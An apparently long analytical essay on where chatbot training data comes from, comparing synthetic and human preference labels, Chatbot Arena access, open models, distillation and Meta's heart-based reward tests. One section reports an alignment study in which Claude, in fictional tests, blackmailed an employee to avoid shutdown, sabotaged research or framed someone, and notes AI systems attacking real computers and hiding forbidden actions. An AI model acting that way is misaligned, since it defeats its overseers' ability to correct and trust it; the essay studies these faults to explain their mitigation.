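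Developers have since moved on from all three. Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, had about 10 million tokens. The more recent Tülu 3 has about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and according to its preface it plays a "crucial role" in training.

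Many developers also use *rubrics*, which are checklists written for a single prompt, usually by a model. A rubric for the tenant's letter might give five points for stating the landlord's duties correctly and two for fitting on a page, and subtract two for threatening a lawsuit. A judge model checks each item, and the total can serve as the reward. A one-page letter that gets the law right but threatens a lawsuit would score five, while a short, polite letter that gets the law wrong would score two, even though the tenant might well prefer the second letter.

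Models can also provide the objections that would otherwise come from users. Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5, with a method like Kleine Buening and colleagues' correction in hindsight, but used a judge model to raise the objections. The judge looked for common bugs in the coding model's attempts and inserted a hint where it found one. Training then moved the coding model towards what it would have written with the hint.

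### AI labels against human labels

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. If so, the low price of AI labels is less of an advantage than it seems, because buying more labels helps only with noise. ("Little bias" here means little bias as a measure of what people prefer. People may still prefer flattery.)

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, compared human and AI labels. They took 155,577 choices between two replies made by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the same replies. Gemini agreed with the visitors 68% of the time. They then trained small reward models, with half a billion parameters, on 45,000 of the human choices, on 110,000 of Gemini's, or on both together. They tested how well each model predicted 547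 other visitors' choices on expert-level prompts.

The 45,000 human choices gave the best result, and Gemini's 110,000 choices gave a poor one. Combining the two sets was better than using Gemini's choices alone, but no better than using only the human choices.

Gemini's preferences probably differ from the visitors' in consistent ways, because random mistakes don't easily explain this result. If each visitor's choice matches the majority view 84% of the time, as estimated earlier for paid annotators, Gemini would have to match it about 76% of the time to agree with individual visitors 68% of the time. If its mistakes were random, its 110,000 labels would be worth about 67,000 human ones and should have won.

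Part of the gap may arise because Driss and colleagues scored the test by loss, which penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A reward model trained on the choices of a consistent judge like Gemini will tend to be confident, and visitors' choices are erratic, so it could rank replies well and still score poorly. The test also consists of Arena votes, which favours training on them, and several of the researchers work at Arena. The result concerns only the first target, pleasing users.

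The visitors' choices were a much worse guide to correctness. Driss and colleagues trained a reward model on all 155,577 choices and tested it on mathematics, science and coding questions for which the better reply had been identified by qualified annotators or from known answers. Its loss was 0.66, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. Overconfidence may have raised the model's loss here too.

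A small set of better judgements helped a lot in both cases. Driss and colleagues gave every training pair a starting weight of one. They calculated how the loss on a separate "target" set would change if each pair counted slightly more, then raised the weights of pairs that lowered the loss and reduced the weights of pairs that increased it, repeating this over several training runs. With 3,000 expert-level Arena votes as the target, Gemini's labels came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture beat both. With 6,796 checked pairs in mathematics, science and coding as the target, the loss on that set fell from 0.66 to 0.56. A developer could buy a few thousand careful judgements and use them to get more out of cheap labels, whether from a model or from the public.

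After LIMA succeeded with 1,000 examples, *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could also discard most of its preference data and keep only the best. Yu, Wu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model using 264,000 public preference pairs, about two thirds judged by people and the rest by versions of GPT-4. They tried several ways of selecting the best 10,000 pairs, including four from earlier work, but training on a random 100,000 pairs gave better results than any of them. They suspect that which data is "better" depends on the model, as Zhang and colleagues later argued.

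They also tried having a model judge fresh replies.

| Preference training | Arena-Hard | Knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| 10,000 existing pairs | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| 100,000 existing pairs | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| 10,000 existing pairs, then 10,000 new ones judged by a model | 14.6 | 55.32 |

For the last row, Gemma generated five new replies to each prompt, and PairRM, a model built to compare replies, picked the best and the worst. These 10,000 on-policy pairs raised Gemma's score on Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4o, almost as much as 90,000 more of the old pairs did. They did not improve scores on the knowledge and reasoning tests. A developer can make such pairs whenever its model changes, without asking users for feedback.

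### Sending the hard cases to people

Lambert writes that early studies, relying mostly on tests of chat, found that AI feedback could replace human feedback entirely. Later studies that also tested skills such as reasoning got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

This can save a lot of money. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 comparisons and sends 5,000 to experts at $10 each and the rest to a model at one cent each. The total cost is about $51,000, compared with $1 million for using only experts.

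But the developer has to know which comparisons are difficult. Swapping the order of the two replies can reveal some of them, because a judge model may change its answer, but it will not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge was most likely to overlook errors that a model could not have fixed without the user's help, which are the cases people most need to see. To build Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs that resembled the reward model's known mistakes, but they needed human labels to identify those mistakes.

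There may also be many disagreements to sort out. *Instruction Quality Matters*, a 2026 study of rewriting prompts, found that a reward model agreed with most human judges in 71.4% of cases. If people had to label all the other cases, they would label more than a quarter of the data. Some of these pairs are probably close enough that either label would do.

### Teaching Claude why

Some of the best results with synthetic data concern the third target, behaving as the developer's principles require. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, Claude handled a company's email, learned that an employee was about to shut it down, and found evidence that this employee was having an affair. Claude sometimes blackmailed the employee. Two other tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or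 to frame someone for a crime.

Anthropic's alignment training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which Claude had no tools such as an email account. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. More chats of the same kind, whether from users or annotators, would probably not have prepared the model for situations where it had tools.

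The researchers first tried training on situations like those in the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of these situations, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on them lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF was even less effective, apparently because that model was no better than Claude at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

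Next, the researchers improved the replies by giving Claude extra instructions as it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. In the new replies, Claude was more likely to explain why sabotage or blackmail would be wrong, whereas before it had often just ignored the opportunity. Training on replies with these explanations made far more difference than training on good behaviour alone.

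In the most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude advised them.

| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
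| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues describe the last result as zero in their introduction, but their later figures imply about 1%.

To make the advice data, Claude took a section of its constitution and invented a user with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. It improved the wording of the request and drafted a reply. Then it reread the exchange alongside that section and rewrote the reply to fit the section. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped this final rewrite, and 2% when they skipped improving the user's request.

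Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data itself and the problems were invented, so the improvement came from neither a stronger model nor users. Sonnet 4 could evidently recognise good advice when it was given the relevant principle and time to revise, and training made it give such advice without either. Kutasov and colleagues did not try the same procedure on real users' dilemmas, which may work better than invented ones.

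Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They did this before teaching the models to chat, because they found that documents taught the constitution's contents better than questions and answers did. In one series of experiments, a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was written to address blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters with good "mental health", such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents survived later reinforcement learning.

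More varied training data also helped. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its existing exercises in refusing harmful requests, the model's behaviour in the three tests improved somewhat faster, even though the exercises never required the tools.

### How far the lessons carry

Training on situations like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. A developer that trains on its own tests may therefore hide a fault without fixing it. Training on the advice data gave better results on an older version of the audits.

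Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to prevent reward hacking if other parts of training encourage it.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, was less encouraging. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

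The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models from 2025 and measured success mainly on three scenarios, and the training in their own first attempt generalised poorly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, also from May 2026, Anthropic reports that teaching a model the contents of its specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, improves how it generalises from later alignment training. But because Lindsey's assessment is more recent, Kutasov and colleagues' results are best read as showing that training on synthetic data can generalise well, and that a developer has to check each time whether it has.

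AI can also do much of the work of deciding what data to make. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one of ten faults at a time to fix, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, then tried again. The best methods greatly reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had not optimised for, to long simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well.

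Before these agents could start, someone had to notice each fault and build a test to measure it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three public tests that the agents used for privacy violations.

### Synthetic people

Synthetic data has worked less well for imitating users. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a month Wu and Khatua spent trying to make it work for HumanLM, a Stanford project that trains models to respond as real people would. They asked models to comment on Reddit posts, including one about whether politics and social media are ruining people's lives. With simple instructions, a model gave a balanced answer. With more careful instructions, it took a side but gave much the same reasons every time. Real commenters also mocked the poster or objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many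 people don't have.

They then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic comments and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning method. The reward was BERTScore, which here measured how similar in meaning the model's comment was to the one in the dataset. It rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic comments and barely changed for the one trained on real comments.

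To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured the probability that Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either dataset, assigned to the comments. Comments by GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own, while those by real people were generally less probable and varied far more. Wu and Khatua conclude that training on synthetic comments taught the model to write like other language models, which it could nearly do already.

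That seems plausible, but Wu and Khatua don't report testing the model trained on synthetic comments against real people's comments, so their claim that its progress would not have carried over is an inference. The flat reward on real comments may also have another cause. If one person mocks a post and the next agrees with it, no single comment can resemble both, so BERTScore may stay low even for a good imitation of one of them. The experiment shows that a rising reward on synthetic data doesn't prove progress with real people, but it provides weaker evidence that synthetic data taught the model nothing useful.

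An assistant doesn't have to write like a Reddit user, so this doesn't directly count against synthetic data for training assistants. But it matters for experiments in which a model plays the user, as o3 did for Jin and colleagues. If simulated users all react in the same few ways, a chatbot can learn to please them and still fail with people who react differently. Wu and Khatua think a small amount of real data might help as a starting point for more varied synthetic data, but they chose to use only real data for their own project.

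### The human data inside synthetic data

Much synthetic data draws partly on human data. In Driss and colleagues' experiment, Gemini supplied only the choices, and Arena's visitors wrote the prompts. In Constitutional AI, the model compared pairs of replies from an earlier RLHF dataset.

Human labels can also decide which AI judgements a developer keeps. *RightDiff* (November 2026) describes a way to train a judge model on public preference data. For each pair of replies, a large Qwen model lists the differences, writes a rubric, applies it and picks a winner. The procedure discards the whole analysis if the winner contradicts the dataset's label. Of the public datasets it uses, the largest one covering general conversation relied partly on human verification.

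Developers can also use a model to improve the prompts. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that better-written prompts tended to have higher-scoring replies in most of the public preference datasets it examined. *Instruction Quality Matters* found that rewriting poor prompts generally improved training. But rewritten prompts are less like what people type, so training on them may make a model better at answering clear questions without preparing it for vague ones.

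The AI models that judge replies also depend on human feedback. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on it before anyone used these models as judges. Without it, their judgements would probably be much worse.

Once a company has trained a model on human feedback, anyone who can use the model gets some of the benefit for less than a cent per judgement, so these results don't prove that everyone still depends on the owners of user data. Lambert describes training open models on the outputs of closed ones as common practice. Much of the original feedback also came from paid workers, such as the 40 contractors behind InstructGPT. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote the advice data, in May 2025, three months before it began asking consumers for permission to train on their ordinary chats, so the model's judgement probably owed little to a large private store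 of such chats.

Some labels need no human opinion. One of RightDiff's datasets was made by deliberately adding bugs to working programs, so the developer already knows which version is better.

A more serious worry is that models will get worse if developers keep training them on one another's output. A model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can lose rare facts and unusual styles, a problem called *model collapse*. Lambert considers this largely avoidable if developers filter the data, use several models to write it and mix in some human data. Mixing in human data requires a continuing supply of human writing, though not necessarily from private conversations.

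The case for human choices is strongest when the aim is to please people, as in Driss and colleagues' main comparison. But the human choices that did better there were public, and a few thousand of them were enough to make the synthetic labels much more useful.

Lambert reports that academic studies find synthetic preferences about as good as human ones, while the leading companies still treat human preference data as a major advantage over their rivals. The companies may know something they haven't published. Human data might, for example, give them finer control over a product's personality, but according to Lambert nobody has studied this. The human data they value also includes preferences bought from annotators, so their view is only weak evidence that users' own ratings are valuable.

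## Developers with and without large stores of user data compared

It is hard to tell what user data is worth by comparing the models of developers that have hundreds of millions of users with those of developers that have almost none, because the developers also differ in money, computing power and staff. Chatbot Arena offers a somewhat cleaner comparison. Some developers receive far more of its visitors' prompts than others do, and one research team has measured how much a model gains from training on those prompts.

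### Unequal shares of Arena

Chatbot Arena sends each user prompt to two models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep every prompt the model receives. In early 2025, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers had to ask Arena for data and could get only 20% of the conversations involving its model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had together received 62.8% of Arena's data, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. Entering more models brings in more prompts. When the team entered three variants of a model instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the site in the month before it launched Llama 4. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Arena that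 visitors saw its models too rarely.

These quantities are small next to a popular chatbot's own logs. Arena had collected about three million votes, or about six million requests to models, and OpenAI's one-fifth share is about 1.2 million requests. Based on the earlier guess of one usable rating per thousand users, ChatGPT would collect that many ratings in a week.

To estimate how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one of Cohere's seven-billion-parameter base models three times. Each run used about 166,000 examples, and only the share that came from Arena changed. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. GPT-4o then compared each model's replies with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena visitors.

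| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 50,000 or so Arena examples raised the win rate by 19 points, and another 67,000 raised it by only 7 points. Arena had already published more than 100,000 conversations from the summer of 2024. A developer without privileged access could therefore probably have got most of this gain.

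### What the extra wins measure

Singh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned patterns specific to one test without improving in general. They point out that Arena's prompts repeat. Of the prompts that reached their models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates shrank a typical month's prompts by about a fifth.

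But repetition can't explain much of a doubled win rate. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* also found that about a quarter of each day's prompts resembled earlier ones under a looser definition. These were largely greetings, well-known trick questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and prompts that people tried on several models. Few of those would get into a test that selects for difficult prompts.

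A more likely explanation is that the training examples and the test prompts came from the same kind of people. Many Arena visitors are software developers, and they like puzzles. One published set of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A model trained on this audience's requests will probably do better on its later ones, as InstructGPT did on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The improvement in following instructions, as judged by GPT-4o, is real, but it may not help other kinds of users, such as a tenant with a broken boiler.

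The Arena examples may also have contained better replies to imitate, since Arena conversations include answers from some of the strongest models of the time. If the examples used those answers, Cohere's model learned from its rivals as well as from the public's prompts. Singh and colleagues changed the prompts and replies together, so their experiment can't separate their effects. They also didn't measure what visitors' votes would have added.

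The evidence that the gain was narrow is also weak. It consists of the MMLU scores, and training on chats is unlikely to improve results on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A test on ordinary chats from a different audience, such as WildBench's, would have been more informative.

LMArena, the company that ran the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a model, with no human votes, so the experiment can't support any claim about gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen Arena-Hard because its ranking of models correlates at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models trained in the usual ways, and a model trained heavily on Arena conversations might do better or worse with GPT-4o as the judge than with people. LMArena is right that human voters never judged these three models.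 The experiment is still the best available evidence that access to a particular audience's conversations helps a model with that audience's requests.

### Who gets Arena's conversations now

Arena's rules on sharing have changed several times. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, promised to periodically publish 20% of its votes, together with the prompts and replies. After the dispute, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to publish all the votes used for the public ranking from July 1, 2025, with the names of the models, but only a portion of the prompts and replies. Names and votes are enough to recompute the ranking but not to train a reward model, which needs the replies as input. LMArena (2025) did release 140,000 conversations in July 2025.

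Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) offers the public only "portions" of the data. Developers that test unreleased models on the site receive conversation data to help improve them. The later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps both terms. Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards, which is useful for studying rankings but not for training a chatbot.

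Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argued for releasing all of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues wanted to limit how many variants a company could test, but limits would let companies that had already collected a lot of data keep their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo reasoned that if everyone could train on all of Arena's data, a rich company would gain little by privately collecting more preference data. The scaling studies support this, at least for data of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo also considered training on Arena's data legitimate, since a developer that wants to please people has good reason to learn from their preferences. On this view, the training is unfair only when some developers can do much more of it than others.

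Small developers can also use the private channel. LMArena replied to Singh and colleagues that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025. A developer with no chatbot of its own can enter a model and receive real people's conversations with it, which old public logs can't supply. However, these conversations come only from Arena's users, and the developer will get far fewer of them than a company that enters dozens of models.

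### Models built without users

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the data behind its Olmo models, so outsiders can see what a developer without a large chatbot trains on. It released Olmo 3, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, in November 2025 (Ai2's *Olmo 3* is the announcement). The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the prompts, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list. These are some of the main sources for the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning:

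| Source of prompts | Supervised examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real users | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| Instructions with precise requirements | 136,833 | 41,724 |
| Python programming | 186,345 | 24,096 |
| Science questions | 99,268 | 26,134 |
| Use of software tools | 227,579 | – |
| CoCoNot, requests a model should not simply carry out | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| Synthetic conversations of several turns | – | 10,000 |

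WildChat supplied about a seventh of the 2.1 million supervised examples and a fifth of the 150,000 preference pairs. It supplied only prompts, and the preferences did not come from its users. Many of the pairs relied on a rule of thumb called delta learning, which assumes that a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker model's, without anyone comparing the two. A GPT model judged the replies in other pairs. Such methods tend to reward long replies, so Ai2 adjusted the preference data to favour shorter ones.

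Olmo 3 is therefore close to the fourth copy in the fair test described at the start, which uses public prompts and a model's judgements. Anyone can repeat the recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* reports using both stages on its own models and omitting only the reinforcement learning that follows.

According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account from inside the team, the seven-billion-parameter versions were the best of their size from any Western developer. That leaves open whether Alibaba's Qwen was better, a useful comparison because Alibaba has a large chatbot business.

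Kleine Buening and colleagues tested Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B before training them on users' complaints. Olmo was level with Qwen on AlpacaEval (50.4 against 49.3), a little behind on IFEval (80.2 against 83.9) and far behind on Arena-Hard's hard prompts (1.7 against 14.0). If Alibaba's users were the reason for Qwen's lead, one would expect the gap to be widest on ordinary chat, where their reactions are most informative. Developers need users least for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. This version of Olmo had been through preference training but not yet reinforcement learning, which probably accounts for part of the gap on hard prompts.

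Ai2's earlier recipe, Tülu 3 (2024), started from Llama 3.1, the same base model Meta used for its own chat model, so the two can be compared without a difference in base model. In Ai2's tests of the eight-billion-parameter versions, Tülu 3 was about two points ahead of Meta's model on IFEval, about ten points ahead on both AlpacaEval and an average of several safety tests, and three points behind on MMLU. Public prompts and a GPT model's judgements were therefore enough to match a far richer company's model on instruction following, and to beat it on safety as Ai2 measured it. However, Ai2 chose the tests and used some of them to develop its recipe. Meta has billions of users on its social networks, but it described paid annotators as the source of Llama 3's preference data, so the comparison is mostly between synthetic judgements and those of paid annotators.

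These models are small, and Ai2 has not tried to compete with the largest ones. *Introducing Olmicro* presents Ai2's newest language models, which have at most 2.7 billion parameters and no post-training. The strongest models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have very large numbers of users.

The history of the leading companies makes it doubtful that user data put them ahead. Anthropic competed closely with OpenAI for years before August 2025, when it began asking consumers whether it could train on their ordinary chats. xAI was founded only in 2023, yet its Grok-3 reached the top of Chatbot Arena on March 4, 2025, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI had by then been collecting feedback through ChatGPT for more than two years. Arena ranks models by how well they please its visitors, which is where OpenAI's head start should have helped most. Companies can inflate their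 rankings by testing many variants and publishing the best, so the exact order at the top means little. Still, a newcomer could hardly have come that close if a long record of user feedback were essential.

xAI did have an enormous amount of computing power, as well as the posts on X, Musk's social network. The same difficulty affects every comparison of this kind. A company with many users usually also has more computing power, a stronger base model, more researchers and a bigger budget for annotators. The $500,000 annotation contract that Lambert calls small would be a serious expense for a non-profit. Any of these could produce the lead that users appear to produce. When a developer without users falls behind, then, there are too many possible reasons to blame the missing data. When it keeps up, the result is more informative, because it shows that user data was not necessary for that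 level of performance on that test.

### Copying a rival that has users

A developer without users can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger model from a company that has them, which is called *distillation*. Suppose ChatGPT has learned from millions of reactions that people want short letters to their landlords. A rival sends it thousands of requests for such letters and trains its own model on the replies. The rival's model will then write short letters too, even though the rival collected no feedback from tenants. The rival doesn't need to know which of ChatGPT's habits came from users, annotators or the base model, because training on the replies copies them all together.

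The best models with downloadable weights now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

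If the official is right, training on a rival's outputs can replace much of what the leading companies have, including whatever they learned from users. But the official has an interest in blaming distillation, and the developers have an interest in playing it down. Neither account separates what users contributed to the American models from everything else that went into them.

The Chinese companies are also a poor example of developers without users, because Alibaba and DeepSeek run popular chatbots and can collect their own prompts and complaints. Those prompts make distillation easier, since a developer copying a stronger model needs realistic requests to send it. A developer with no users has to take requests from WildChat or invent them, and will learn little about how the stronger model handles requests the developer didn't think of.

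Some of the value of user data can't be copied in this way. The stronger model's replies reflect its faults as well as its strengths, so a developer that imitates a flattering model will get a flattering model. The developer also learns nothing from those replies about how people react to mistakes that only its own model makes. It can copy a model only after the other company has made it available, so it tends to stay behind. One would expect copying to cause a lag of some months, but restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could also cause it.

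Distillation therefore substitutes better for the user data a rival has already trained on than for the data the rival will collect next. That may be enough for a developer content to be slightly behind. Olmo 3's training relies on a milder form of distillation, using a GPT model as the judge.

### A public store of conversations

Governments and researchers have also tried to collect user data that anyone can use. The largest effort outside English is probably the French government's compar:IA, a website modeled on Chatbot Arena and run by the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). Visitors vote and can also react to single messages. After they vote, the site estimates how much energy each model used.

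Between October 2024 and February 2026, the site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes on 104 models. About 89% of the prompts were in French and 8.6% in English, and no other language reached 1%. Only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M is in French, or about 15,000 conversations, so the site has added substantially to the French data that is publicly available. It is expanding to other European languages, beginning with Danish, and aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each.

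That is fewer than 4,000 votes a week, about one three-hundredth of the number guessed earlier for ChatGPT. The difference matters less than it seems because, in Aouad and colleagues' experiment with simulated ratings, a reward model made most of its improvement within the first 300,000 comparisons, and compar:IA has collected nearly that many.

But not all of the votes can be used for training. The datasets have an open licence, but developers may use replies from proprietary models, and from some models with downloadable weights, only for analysis and evaluation. Of the 104 models, 29 are proprietary. If the site showed all 104 equally often, only about half of the votes would compare two replies from non-proprietary models, and excluding the other restricted models would leave fewer. A developer could still have its own model answer the prompts, but the votes would not apply to the new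 answers.

So far there is little evidence of what training on the data achieves. Termignon and colleagues report no experiment of their own. By their count, 778 people had requested access to the datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In an October 2025 survey of those users, eight of the 25 respondents (32%) said they had used the data to train models. Others may have done so without telling the team, since companies seldom disclose what they train on. But nobody appears to have published the obvious test, a comparison of a model trained on French votes with the same model trained on translated English ones.

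Such a test has some promise, since Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that a variety of users helped, and more than 300,000 people have visited compar:IA. But many of those visitors came through schools and universities. Science and education make up 32% of the topics, and an online course in digital skills was expected to bring in 1.5 million students during 2026. A pupil comparing chatbots as a classroom exercise is in a different position from somebody who needs an answer. The site requires no account and records no ages or occupations, so researchers can't correct for who votes by giving under-represented groups more weight, as Meng's formula suggests they would need to.

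Visitors to a public site also hold back work documents and confidential matters because they know their prompts may be published. The tenant might ask compar:IA about housing law in general, but would probably not paste in the landlord's emails. Private logs contain such conversations, which a public site can't easily obtain. Termignon and colleagues suggest separate sites for professions such as public administration, with a known group of participants and stricter access.

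Open human feedback can be useful even if there is less of it than a company holds privately. Researchers can use public votes to study biases that companies can examine only in their own data, such as a preference for long, confident replies full of emojis, and to test ways of removing them before training. Small languages may benefit most, because companies have less commercial reason to study what Danish speakers want than what English speakers want. In February 2026, compar:IA had only 1,240 prompts in Danish. A few tens of thousands more would be a small addition to ChatGPT's logs, but they could make up most of the Danish preference data available for training outside the large companies.

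## Live tests of models trained on users' reactions

A company with its own product can train a model on its users' reactions and then give that model back to them. Public sites such as compar:IA collect people's votes but don't do this. To test the new model, the company can run an *A/B test*, in which it gives some users the new model and others the old one, chosen at random, and counts what each group does. If the difference between the groups is too large to be luck, the new model caused it. Meta has published such tests on a general chatbot, characters for social chat and a tool for writing advertisements. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published results from programmers.

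### Hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to get more hearts.

They compared hearts with thumbs by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot on day one and found that those who left hearts were the most likely to come back. A thumbs-up also predicted returning, but less strongly, and a thumbs-down predicted not returning. But people who enjoy the chatbot both leave hearts and return, so this comparison between users doesn't show that a model which draws more hearts will bring more people back.

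The reward model estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, given up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Meta trained it on a million replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the team added replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the training data. Collecting those 100,000 takes about 100 million replies, so only the owner of a very popular chatbot could do this.

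Each reply came from a different conversation, so the reward model never saw two answers to the same prompt. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired comparisons and kept only one reply from each pair, with a label for whether the annotator had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs, and the gap narrowed as they added data. But the annotators had seen both replies before choosing, while a user who leaves a heart has seen only one. The test therefore shows that the training method can learn from single labels, but not that a heart is as informative as a comparison.

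Meta then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot with three reward models at once. Two scored helpfulness and safety, using paid annotators' comparisons, and the third scored the chance that a user would react with a heart. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one. The team made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. It then randomly assigned each user to one version.

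| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Harmless requests refused | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.1% of replies | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts, so the first received roughly 1,000 hearts, the second 1,097 and the third 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the 28% increase and 1% to 19% for the 9.7% increase. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and one user sends many prompts. Ten users who left ten hearts each would account for the entire 9.7% increase. The 28% increase is almost certainly real, and the 9.7% increase is less certain.

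### What the hearts cost

Hearts measure how much the model pleases its users. The helpfulness score is closer to the second target, following instructions well, and it fell. Han and colleagues describe the third version's drop as 16%, but a percentage of a Bradley-Terry score means little because only gaps between scores matter. The gap here is 0.25, so the helpfulness model predicts that, for a typical prompt, annotators would prefer the first version's reply to the third's about 56% of the time, and to the second's about 52% of the time. These losses are modest, and they are a reward model's estimates, since the study doesn't report asking people to compare the versions' helpfulness.

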